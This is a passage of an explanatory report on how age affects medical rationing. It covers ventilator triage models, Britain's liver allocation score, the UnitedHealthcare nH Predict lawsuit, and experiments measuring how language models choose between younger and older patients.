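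The records also included no patients whose ventilator had been taken away and given to someone else, so the researchers had to assume a death rate for such patients. They used 99 percent for their main results, although their clinical colleagues thought 90 or 95 percent more reasonable.

### The goal can matter more than the variable

The goal people choose for a model can affect old patients more than the decision to include age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients need the same bed. A 40-year-old has a 50 percent chance of surviving with treatment and would then live another 40 years. An 80-year-old has a 60 percent chance and would then live another eight. A program designed to save the most lives would give the bed to the older patient. One designed to save the most life-years would multiply each patient's chance of survival by the years they would then live, and give the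 bed to the younger patient, who has 20 expected years compared with 4.8 for the older.

Both programs can use the same predictions of survival, and both have the patients' ages. Under the second goal, the older patient could not get the bed even with a 100 percent chance of survival, because that would save only eight years. The younger patient's chance would have to fall below 12 percent for the older patient to rank first. For these two people, the goal of saving life-years works almost like an age limit, although the program contains no explicit one. Defenders of life-years and critics such as van Ark disagree about whether that is fair.

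Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years need not conflict on average. In the Rochester simulation, ranking by age did both, and it saved 3,408 more life-years per thousand patients than a lottery. Herington and colleagues conclude that there was no trade-off, which is true of the totals, but old patients had a good deal to lose from the choice of rule. If all the additional years had gone to the 28.7 additional survivors, each would have gained almost 119 years. Most of those years must instead have come from saving younger people in place of older ones.

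Smaller choices can have a similar effect. The Bronx model assigned a penalty of 100 to a death and 1 to a survival, and raised both by 10 percent for each further period on the ventilator. The increase for long stays would tend to count against older COVID-19 patients, who stayed longer in Dutch intensive care than younger ones. The results changed little when the researchers tried other values. But a developer who set the increase much higher could push old patients down the list without using their ages.

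### When predictions change the records

Every model learns from the care that past patients received. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has records of 100 old patients with failing lungs. Doctors ventilated 40, and half survived. They did not ventilate the other 60, and a tenth survived, so 26 of the 100 survived in all. If doctors had ventilated all 100, and the rest had done as well as the first 40, 50 would have survived. The doctors had probably chosen the fitter patients, so the true figure may be lower than 50, but we cannot tell from the records how much lower.

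A model trained on these outcomes, without data on who was ventilated, will predict a 26 percent chance of survival for an old patient. If the hospital then reserves ventilators for people with a chance above 30 percent, doctors will ventilate none of the old patients, and only ten in 100 will survive. The staff will think the model was, if anything, too optimistic. When its developers update it with the new records, it will predict 10 percent.

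Timmermans described the same circle in emergency rooms, where the staff's expectations played the role that the computer plays here. Real records may already contain this circle. The three Swedish hospitals sent hardly any COVID-19 patients aged 80 or over to intensive care, so a model trained on their records would have almost no data on how much that care can help people of that age.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out mathematically when a model's accuracy hides such harm. It considers two groups of patients, those with a certain characteristic and those without it, at a hospital that has given a treatment either to everyone or to no one. The hospital then adopts a model and treats only patients whose predicted outcome is good enough. The paper calls the model harmful if either group does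 worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. The paper proves that when the treatment helps both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling, and that it is also harmful if the hospital had previously treated everyone.

In an invented example, a hospital ventilates 100 young and 100 old patients, and 70 of the young and 50 of the old survive. A model that predicts death only from whether a patient is old has an AUROC of about 0.60. The hospital then stops ventilating old patients, and only 10 of the next 100 survive, while survival among the young stays the same. Forty more people die, but because old age now predicts death much better, the model's AUROC rises to about 0.81, which by the usual convention changes its rating from poor to good.

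The same rise in AUROC can also reflect a benefit to patients. If the hospital had previously ventilated nobody, and the model led it to ventilate the young, the AUROC would rise because more young people survived. Nobody can tell from the AUROC alone which of the two has happened, so interpreting it requires knowing what the hospital did before.

Poor calibration is a better warning sign. In the invented hospital, the model predicted that half the old patients would survive, but only a tenth did. The usual response is to update the model with recent records, which makes its predictions match the results again and removes the warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed outcomes.

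Choosing patients by expected survival can deny treatment to those who would benefit most, as with palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest expected survival will refuse them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital ends up treating the patients who gain least. A hospital could make the same mistake with age if old patients do worse overall but gain as much from a ventilator as young patients.

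Medical progress can widen the gap. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule under which hospitals refuse ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients, their records will never show any benefit from later improvements to the machine.

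Acting on a prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether it was correct, even when doing so doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors predict that a man will die and withdraw his ventilator, his death isn't evidence that they were right, even if he would have died the next day anyway.

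*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help only if such patients exist. Where hospitals have hardly ever ventilated people over 80, giving less weight to the other records leaves a model almost no data on this age group.

### Why deleting age may not remove it

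Deleting age from a model does not stop the model from using it if other variables carry the same information, as kidney function, frailty, dementia and the number of other illnesses all do to some extent. In the United States, a patient's insurance can also indicate age, because most people join Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, at 65.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 10 percent of young patients and 40 percent of old patients. Weak kidneys do not affect the risk, but they are more common with age: 10 of 100 young patients have them, and 60 of 100 old patients. About 36 percent of all patients with weak kidneys will then die, compared with 19 percent of the others, so a model without age will predict a higher risk for patients with weak kidneys. On average, it will still predict a higher risk for old patients (29 percent) than for young ones (21 percent).

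Removing age has also made the model unfair to individuals. It gives a young patient with weak kidneys a 36 percent risk, when the true risk is 10 percent, and a healthy old patient a 19 percent risk, when the true risk is 40 percent. Part of the penalty for old age now falls on younger patients with similar medical data, many of whom may be disabled or chronically ill.

SOFA is different, because its components hardly track age. In the validation cohort, patients over 80 had a slightly lower average SOFA score than those under 40. Leaving age out of SOFA therefore removes most of age's influence, but also causes the loss of accuracy that Hermsen and colleagues measured. A developer who deletes age will keep some of its effect through proxies or lose some accuracy, and often both.

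Written protocols use age in similar ways. Walsh and colleagues list the criteria of the protocols they simulate with 2,365 ventilated patients in New York City. They have published the method but not yet the results. A Canadian protocol puts severely frail people with dementia in the lowest priority group, a criterion that doesn't mention age but applies mostly to old people. The same group includes anyone aged 80 or over with a frailty score of 5 or more. The Pennsylvania protocol counts kidney failure as a severe illness only in patients older than 75.

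### How to test for an effect of age

If a model uses age directly, testers can change only the age in a patient's record and see whether the patient's place in the ranking moves. Raising the age from 45 to 78, for example, adds 6 points to the 4C score. This test finds no effect in a model that omits age, even if other variables act as proxies for it. Testers can instead train a second model to predict patients' ages from the remaining variables. If its predictions are accurate, those variables still contain information about age.

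A score may contain information about age without doing any harm, so the next step is to compare outcomes by age, as Miller and colleagues did for Black and White patients with equal scores. If old patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent die less often than young patients with the same prediction, the model overestimates the risk of old patients relative to young ones. By this test, SOFA underestimates the risk of old patients and overestimates that of young ones.

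A self-fulfilling model would pass this test. In the invented hospital that stopped ventilating old patients, the updated model predicts that 10 percent of them will survive, and 10 percent do. Testers therefore need data on old patients who received the treatment. Useful data can come from periods with enough ventilators or from hospitals that treat very old people more readily. If a protocol breaks ties by lottery, testers can fairly compare the winners with the losers, because only chance decided who was treated.

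Testers can also look at the patients a rule excludes, as Grand-Clément and colleagues did when they counted how many of New York's excluded patients would have survived on a ventilator. A test for age would compare old and young patients who narrowly missed the cut-off. If the old patients would have survived more often, they needed a better prognosis than the young to qualify under the rule.

None of these tests shows whether a model saves lives once doctors act on it. To find out, researchers would have to compare deaths at hospitals that use the model with deaths at similar hospitals that do not. Nobody has done this for ventilator triage, and an ethical trial would be hard to design. The hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied never ran out of ventilators, and neither did those in the Bronx, so all the estimates of lives saved come from simulations.

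## Two algorithms that already ration care: British livers and American nursing care

Researchers have tested ventilator triage models only in simulations, but two other formulas already affect who gets care. One has ranked people waiting for a donor liver in Britain since 2018. The other, nH Predict, forecasts how long older Americans will need nursing care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit alleges that the insurer UnitedHealthcare used it to cut that care short.

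Britain has fewer donor livers than patients who need one, so each transplant leaves someone else waiting. The American case is a different kind of rationing. When an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home bed, it saves money, but the bed does not usually go to a sicker patient.

### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this. For most patients, the scheme bases offers on calculated benefit, meaning how much longer a person is likely to live with a transplant than without one.

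Most countries rank patients by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* This gives livers to the people closest to death, but some are so ill that they die soon after the operation. Ranking by survival after the operation favours patients who could have waited. Ranking by benefit considers both urgency and post-transplant survival. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared all three methods with the old system. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave patients the most years of life overall.

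The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor. One statistical model estimates the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years without a transplant. The sum of those chances is the number of days the patient can expect to live during that period. A second model does the same for the patient after a transplant with the liver on offer. The score is the second total minus the first, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver first.

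In an invented example, a liver would suit both Helen, who is 66, and Sam, who is 30. Over the next five years, Helen can expect to live 1 year without a transplant and 4.2 years with one, so her score is 3.2 years. Sam can expect to live 2.6 years without a transplant and 4.6 with one. His score is 2 years, so Helen gets the liver.

### Why younger patients scored lower

The result changes if the calculation covers the rest of their lives. Suppose Helen would live 14 years with the transplant and one without, while Sam would live 35 years with it and three without. Helen would gain 13 years and Sam 32, but the five-year limit leaves out nearly all of Sam's gain. Most transplant patients survive most of the first five years, so the second model's predictions differ little between young and old. The ranking depends mainly on how soon the first model predicts each patient would die without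 a transplant. Younger people tend to survive longer with the same degree of liver disease, so they score lower.

To overtake Helen, Sam would have to become so ill that the model predicted he would live for less than 1.4 of the next five years. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that for patients under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" (quoted in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The remark applies to the ranked list, and some younger patients still get livers by other routes, such as the separate arrangements for people with sudden liver failure.

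The aim of saving life-years usually favours the young, but the scheme counts only the next five years, which reverses the effect. A five-year forecast is more reliable than a thirty-year one, but the short period was also a choice about who would come first.

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes a different fault. The score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, which pushed cancer patients down the list. This is probably because doctors put people with liver cancer on the list only while their tumours are small, and many of these people still have fairly good liver function, so in the records they outlive other patients.

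In a second study, published in 2024, Attia and colleagues modelled how the score treated patients of different ages and found that younger patients had lower priority than older ones with equally severe liver disease. Younger people already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias*, but the gap has since widened.

In the scheme's favour, fewer people now die in the short term while waiting, and death rates on the list, once higher for older patients, are about equal across ages. Someone who wants everyone who needs a liver today to have the same chance of surviving the wait could call this an improvement. A defender of fair innings would object that Sam has lived less than half as long as Helen and should come first. The scheme's own goal of saving the most years of life also counts against the five-year limit, unless longer forecasts would be too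 unreliable to use.

*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023) is a letter to *The Lancet* about the score from clinicians in Leeds and London, one of whom had worked on the scheme with Allen. Attia's group replied in the same issue. The score still included the limit when the second study appeared.

Patient groups had warned about the effect on younger people before researchers confirmed it. The formula was not secret, and AI Snake Oil argues that people can understand how such a system behaves without knowing its internal workings. Changing Sam's age to 66 and recalculating would have revealed the problem in minutes, but it took six years for a published study to measure it. Officials looking for discrimination against the old, the more familiar worry in medicine, would have found that older patients were doing better than before.

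The score also produced an age effect without social death, since nobody involved thought of 30-year-olds as people whose lives were over.

### What nH Predict forecasts

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover under contract with the government. After a stroke or a broken hip, patients often go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and rehabilitation. Medicare pays only while the patient needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere, so somebody has to decide when that need ends.

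UnitedHealthcare has used naviHealth to review such care since July 2019. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company, bought naviHealth in May 2020. The nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar past patients in a database of about six million people, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

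According to UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool forecasts how long a patient will stay in the nursing facility, how much therapy they will have, how much their abilities will improve, whether they may have to return to hospital, and where they are likely to go next. These forecasts can help families plan. If a daughter knows that her father will probably come home in two weeks and need help on the stairs, she has time to arrange that help.

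According to the filing, about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve more care but cannot refuse it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, whom naviHealth calls medical directors. These doctors decide each case on Medicare's criteria and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict.

The forecast can still affect the outcome, even if the doctor who ends a patient's cover never sees it, because coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review. A patient with a forecast of 17 days may face a review in the third week, while one with a forecast of 30 days may not face one until the fourth. If the doctor judges correctly, a patient who still needs care will keep their cover, but each review is another chance to lose it by mistake.

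### Staff and the forecast

Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated naviHealth in 2023. Their findings contradict the company's description of the tool as a guide, according to the summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. Employees told them that managers pressed staff to keep almost exactly to the predicted length of stay or face dismissal. The company also set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected.

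If 100 patients have an average forecast stay of 17 days, a 1 percent target allows their total of 1,700 days to vary by 17. One patient who needs three extra weeks would exceed that allowance unless others left early. The target applies to the group, so a coordinator could in principle meet it while letting some patients stay much longer, but it gives staff a reason to treat every long stay as a problem.

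People defer to forecasts even when nobody threatens their jobs. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 45 percent.

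On the other hand, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of computerized drug safety alerts. Those alerts interrupt work, and dismissing one usually takes a click. Whether staff follow a program seems to depend a good deal on the consequences of disagreeing with it. If STAT's account is right, those consequences could be serious at naviHealth.

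STAT also reported secret rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. In the American case, these rules are the closest parallel to Madrid's criteria, which excluded residents with dementia from hospital. Under a 2013 court settlement, Medicare does not require patients to have a prospect of improving, and skilled care that prevents them from getting worse can also qualify. This weakens the argument, which insurers may make, that a person who cannot follow instructions gains little from therapy.

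### What the lawsuit alleges

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to Potter's account of the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, on behalf of members who allegedly lost benefits because of nH Predict. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that some plaintiffs had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care.

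The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors and knew it was inaccurate, because patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time. That figure covers only refusals that were appealed, though many people have since repeated it as the tool's overall error rate. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. For every 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate would be lower than 90 percent. But patients who did not appeal may have been just as entitled to care and too ill to try, in which case the true rate could be about as high.

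UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of this. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company accepts that Lokken had the fractures and that it did not cover his later care, but denies that nH Predict made that decision. It also says the plaintiffs' reversal figures seem to come partly from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives better evidence that something changed. A document submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) gives its main figures. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent, and its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold. These increases coincided with naviHealth's work for the insurer, but they do not show how much the algorithm contributed,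 because naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and targets. The figures also appear to concern requests made before admission, and the company says that doctors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse those.

### What the court has decided

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the seven claims go ahead (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers decide what to cover.

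The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, and did not mention artificial intelligence. The court therefore has to decide whether the company did what it said, which it can do without considering whether Lokken still needed care. It could find a breach of contract even if the refusal was medically correct.

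Patients usually have to complete Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that the insurer issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that none reached a court. A judge has to treat allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling is not a finding that the insurer did this.

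After a dispute over documents, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over material on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they had designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The court's *Order* (2026) also covers staff evaluations, pay and discipline, which could confirm or refute the reports about the 1 percent target. The company does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. Outsiders will not be able to test the forecasts, so if the plaintiffs win, it will probably be through evidence about how managers used them.

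By autumn 2026 no court had ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's cover, and the judge had not certified the case as a class action. In September the company answered the claim that members had overpaid with a new defence, that courts may not second-guess insurance rates that regulators have approved. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set the end of December 2026 as the deadline for requesting class certification and December 2027 as the earliest date for a trial. But in September the magistrate judge asked both sides to propose later deadlines, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

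Plaintiffs Carol Clemens and William Hull died in January and February 2026, as *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) records. Estates now represent five of the eight named plaintiffs.

### Who sees the reasons, and who can appeal

When cover for a nursing facility is about to end, the patient gets a short standard notice, normally at least two days ahead. According to UnitedHealth's filing, a detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals. Federal rules, not the insurer, set this procedure, but it means that patients have to decide whether to object before they know the full reasons. To stay covered during a first appeal, they normally have to ask for a review by noon on the day before cover ends. A 91-year-old man with a broken leg may not manage this without a relative who can make phone calls.

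Nursing facility staff could help, but they may not know the reasons either. AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* reports that, according to the Senate investigation, naviHealth told care coordinators not to explain to providers by phone how or why it had reached its decisions. Ross and Herman found that patients often did not know an algorithm was involved, so they could not question its calculations. One person they interviewed described patients who had about three months to live and had to spend that time on appeals.

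A patient who loses the first appeal can ask the same outside reviewers to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the 3.2 million refusals of prior approval by all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to Potter. That is roughly 300,000 successful appeals. The 12 percent appeal rate is much higher than the 0.2 percent in the lawsuit, probably because a doctor's office often handles a dispute over prior approval, while a patient whose nursing care is ending may have to act alone and at once.

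Under the liver scheme, a surgeon can decline a liver offered to one patient, but cannot give it to another who seems to need it more. The scheme would not have refused Sam anything, so he would get no refusal letter and would go on waiting. An appeal claiming an error in his case would fail, because the calculation followed the formula correctly. Only a change to the formula could help him, which is why it mattered that patient groups could see the rules.

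### Prior approval in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval in advance. In 2023 it handled fewer than 400,000 approval requests, Potter notes, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial of AI-assisted approval called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

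In the trial, technology companies use AI to check requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The trial excludes emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay, so its decisions are very different from choosing who gets a ventilator.

WISeR has some protections that nH Predict's critics would welcome. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, and doctors can correct and resubmit a refused request as often as necessary. However, the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to refuse requests, much as the 1 percent target gave naviHealth's staff a reason to follow a forecast.

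The formal right of appeal also comes late. A refused request cannot be appealed, so the doctor has to provide the treatment without approval, bill Medicare and wait for the claim to be rejected. Few patients will want an operation on those terms if they may have to pay for it.

Lower spending would be weak evidence that WISeR works, because a program that refused requests at random would also save money. To find out whether the refusals were right, CMS would have to follow the patients who went without treatment and compare their health with that of similar patients in other states.

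## What language models do when choosing between a younger and an older patient

Anyone with the formula for the British liver score can change a patient's age and recalculate, but a language model has no such formula. Any weight it gives to age is contained in billions of numbers, set by training on text, that nobody can read as rules. To find out how age affects its choices, researchers describe invented patients, ask the model which one should get the treatment, then change the details and ask again.

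In most experiments that asked language models to choose between a younger and an older patient, the models favoured the younger one when the two were otherwise similar. The preference was almost absolute in some models and slight in others. Nobody appears to have published a test in which current models allocate ventilators or intensive care beds between patients who differ only in age, although doctors feared having to make that choice in 2020.

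### Kidneys, age and drinking

*Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play doctors who could save only one patient, and ran each of 13 questions 1,000 times. Although all the patients had a similar chance of surviving, the model favoured patients who were young, white and male when the prompt did not describe the doctor, and usually favoured patients who resembled the doctor when it did.

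*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that earlier researchers had put to human volunteers, to compare the models' answers with people's. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. It gave their ages (18, 32, 55 or 90), how many alcoholic drinks a day they had before diagnosis (none, one or two) and how many family members depended on them (none, one or two). In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these respects. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and two DeepSeek models, answered the whole set 60 times. All are old models by late 2026.

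Three pairs of patients differed only in age (18 and 32, 18 and 55, and 32 and 55). Most people chose the younger patient, and the models did so even more consistently. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and both DeepSeek models never chose the older one. These four also always gave the kidney to a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day rather than to a 90-year-old who did not drink.

The questions did not include a prognosis. A model could favour an 18-year-old because a young person will probably get more years from a kidney, because of something like the fair innings argument, or because it learned from its training text to value old people less, and its choice alone would not show which.

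A second experiment tested age against other features. The patients were 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features give eight possible patients and 28 pairs, 16 of which include both a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those each model made in 30 runs.

All the models agreed with people about the two strongest and the two weakest candidates, but many ranked those in between differently. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, though they might choose the 70-year-old if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models gave drinking the most weight. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the light drinker, even when that patient was 70 and had had cancer and the heavy drinker was 30 and otherwise healthy. They therefore favored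 older light drinkers more than people did.

The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and other facts mattered only when the patients were the same age. They chose a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. The Dutch doctors' plan, by contrast, used age only to break ties.

In a third set of questions, on which people had disagreed strongly, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, which favours the young, and to the hours the patient could work afterwards. People gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

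### Models that rarely hesitate

People's answers about these patients varied much more than the models' did. Across the 14 pairs, about 17 percent of human answers went against the majority. The models' share ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This comparison is a little unfair, since 60 answers from one model are more like 60 answers from one person than answers from 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital system would question the same model repeatedly, so patients would face the spread of that model's answers. That seems right, because some of a hundred doctors who each lean towards the young will still choose the older patient in a close case, but none will if they all follow DeepSeek.

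The researchers then added a coin flip as a third option. People chose it in most kinds of pair, but models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

In the main experiment, each model answered a series of questions in one conversation and could see its earlier choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age in that setting. When every question began a new conversation, they put age first and always chose the younger patient. A hospital that tested either model one way and used it the other would misjudge how it treats old people. When only age differed, the preference for the younger patient was much steadier. It held when the researchers removed the earlier answers or swapped the order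 of the patients.

### Training a model to choose as people do

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the desired answers. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models on decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. They used each person's first 30 decisions for training and the remaining ten for testing.

Before the extra training, the models correctly predicted 54 to 58 percent of people's choices, barely better than guessing between two patients. Afterwards they predicted 69 to 77 percent. They also started to flip coins, which they had never done before. However, more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

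A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the patients, predicted 78 percent of the choices. The best fine-tuned model had therefore learned about as much as a short set of rules could express. A hospital that wanted to follow public opinion on these three features could write the rules down, and patients could then read them and object.

A model would also have to choose whose opinion to follow. Most people in these samples favoured the young, so a model that copied them perfectly would too. The samples came mainly from rich Western societies. The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, was an online game in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare. Sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences worldwide, but it was noticeably weaker in countries such as Japan and Taiwan.

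People in one country can also disagree about whether age should count at all. In a survey of the British public about ventilators, published by Lok Chan and colleagues in 2022, age was among the features people most often named as relevant and also among those they most often named as irrelevant. Van Ark, the Dutch minister, would have rejected an age preference no matter how many people held it.

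### When both patients stand to gain the same

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, removed the usual medical reason for choosing the young. Between March and May 2026, they gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 descriptions of two patients with the same condition. Treatment had an 85 percent chance of success for Person A and an 82.5 or 78.75 percent chance for Person B. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 QALYs (years of life weighted by health), so the expected gain was 17 QALYs for A and 16.5 or 15.75 for B.

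The model divided a probability between the two patients, for example 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B, instead of picking one outright. The researchers then added one sentence describing A as a younger adult and B as an older adult, and asked again.

The probability tended to move towards the younger patient. This rarely changed the recommendation, because the younger patient already had the higher probability. The researchers also reversed the sentence to give the older patient the better odds. In several of the DeepSeek and Kimi runs, the probability still moved towards the younger patient.

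If a prompt gives no figures, a model can reasonably assume that a younger patient will live longer after treatment, and may prefer that patient because more life-years would be saved. That reason should disappear when each patient would gain about 20 QALYs. A defender of fair innings would still favour the younger patient, so the shift is not proof of prejudice. The models may also have discounted the stated figures. To gain 20 QALYs, a person of 75 would have to live to at least 95, and a model trained on medical texts may treat that as unlikely.

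The added sentence mattered most when the patients' expected gains were close. In extra runs where those gains differed by 5 QALYs, added descriptions hardly changed the probabilities. Age therefore worked somewhat like a tie-breaker, although nobody had told the models to use one.

Gibson and colleagues tested seven other descriptions in the same way, including low income and caring for a relative. In half of the 32 combinations of model and description, the shift differed significantly depending on whether the model could see its first answer. The difference was clearest for GPT-5-mini. Adding that Person B was a primary caregiver raised the share of runs in which it recommended B by 81 percentage points when it could see its first answer, and by 2.5 points when it answered afresh. DeepSeek mostly showed the opposite pattern, staying closer to its first answer when it could see it.

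The researchers suspect that when a model gets the same question again with one new sentence, it infers that the sentence must matter. Repeating the question with no new facts, or adding only that one patient had an odd case number, caused no significant shift. Hospital staff often update records, for example to add a social worker's note or correct an address, so a model that reconsiders its advice after each change could drift without any new medical information.

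The researchers limit their conclusions to the four models. They do not expect hospitals to use these prompts, and they do not treat the models' probabilities as accurate. Newer models may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not shift at all in a small extra test, but it covered only caregiving and income, so it does not show how they respond to age.

In October 2025, for *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (2026), Gandhi and Balas gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 choices between patients who varied in age, race, gender, occupation and four other features. They told the model that need, prognosis and expected benefit were identical. Whether a patient was 30 or 60 made no significant difference. Being 90 did affect the choice, but age was only the sixth most influential of the eight features. Race and occupation mattered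 most, and the model strongly favoured Indigenous and Black patients over white ones and hourly workers over surgeons and executives.

Their model also chose whichever patient came first in the prompt 77 percent of the time. A designer who listed patients from youngest to oldest could therefore accidentally favor younger ones. The patients were competing for help such as home monitoring, a quick specialist appointment or a grant for rehabilitation equipment, so the result may not carry over to ventilators, where many people think age matters more.

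### Random choice and equal shares

Some models leave the decision to chance. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, in 19 configurations, a choice between two kidney patients who were identical except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs, and had since stopped. Both were described as having the same life expectancy and prospect of recovery. Among people, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier past. The models chose to pick at random in 83 percent of their answers.

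The models agreed with people that patients were responsible for their own habits, but differed over whether this should affect who got the kidney. On a seven-point scale, they rated the unfairness of taking responsibility into account at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. The researchers read the reasoning that five models wrote out before answering and found that the models usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

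This seems to contradict the earlier kidney experiment, in which models almost never flipped a coin and nearly always favoured the lighter drinker. Hosseini and colleagues, who had worked on both experiments, tested whether the wording caused the difference, but the models they retested still chose chance 74 percent of the time when the option was to flip a coin. They conclude that the difference came from the patients. In the earlier experiment, the patients differed in ways that people commonly treat as relevant, such as age, and heavy drinking could suggest a worse prognosis. Once the description ruled out any medical effect of the habit, the models stopped using it to choose.

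The models were also mostly newer, and only Llama 3.3 appeared in both experiments, so some of the change may come from how developers now train them. The setting again affected the results, with the share of random choices falling from 83 to 64 percent when each question began a new conversation.

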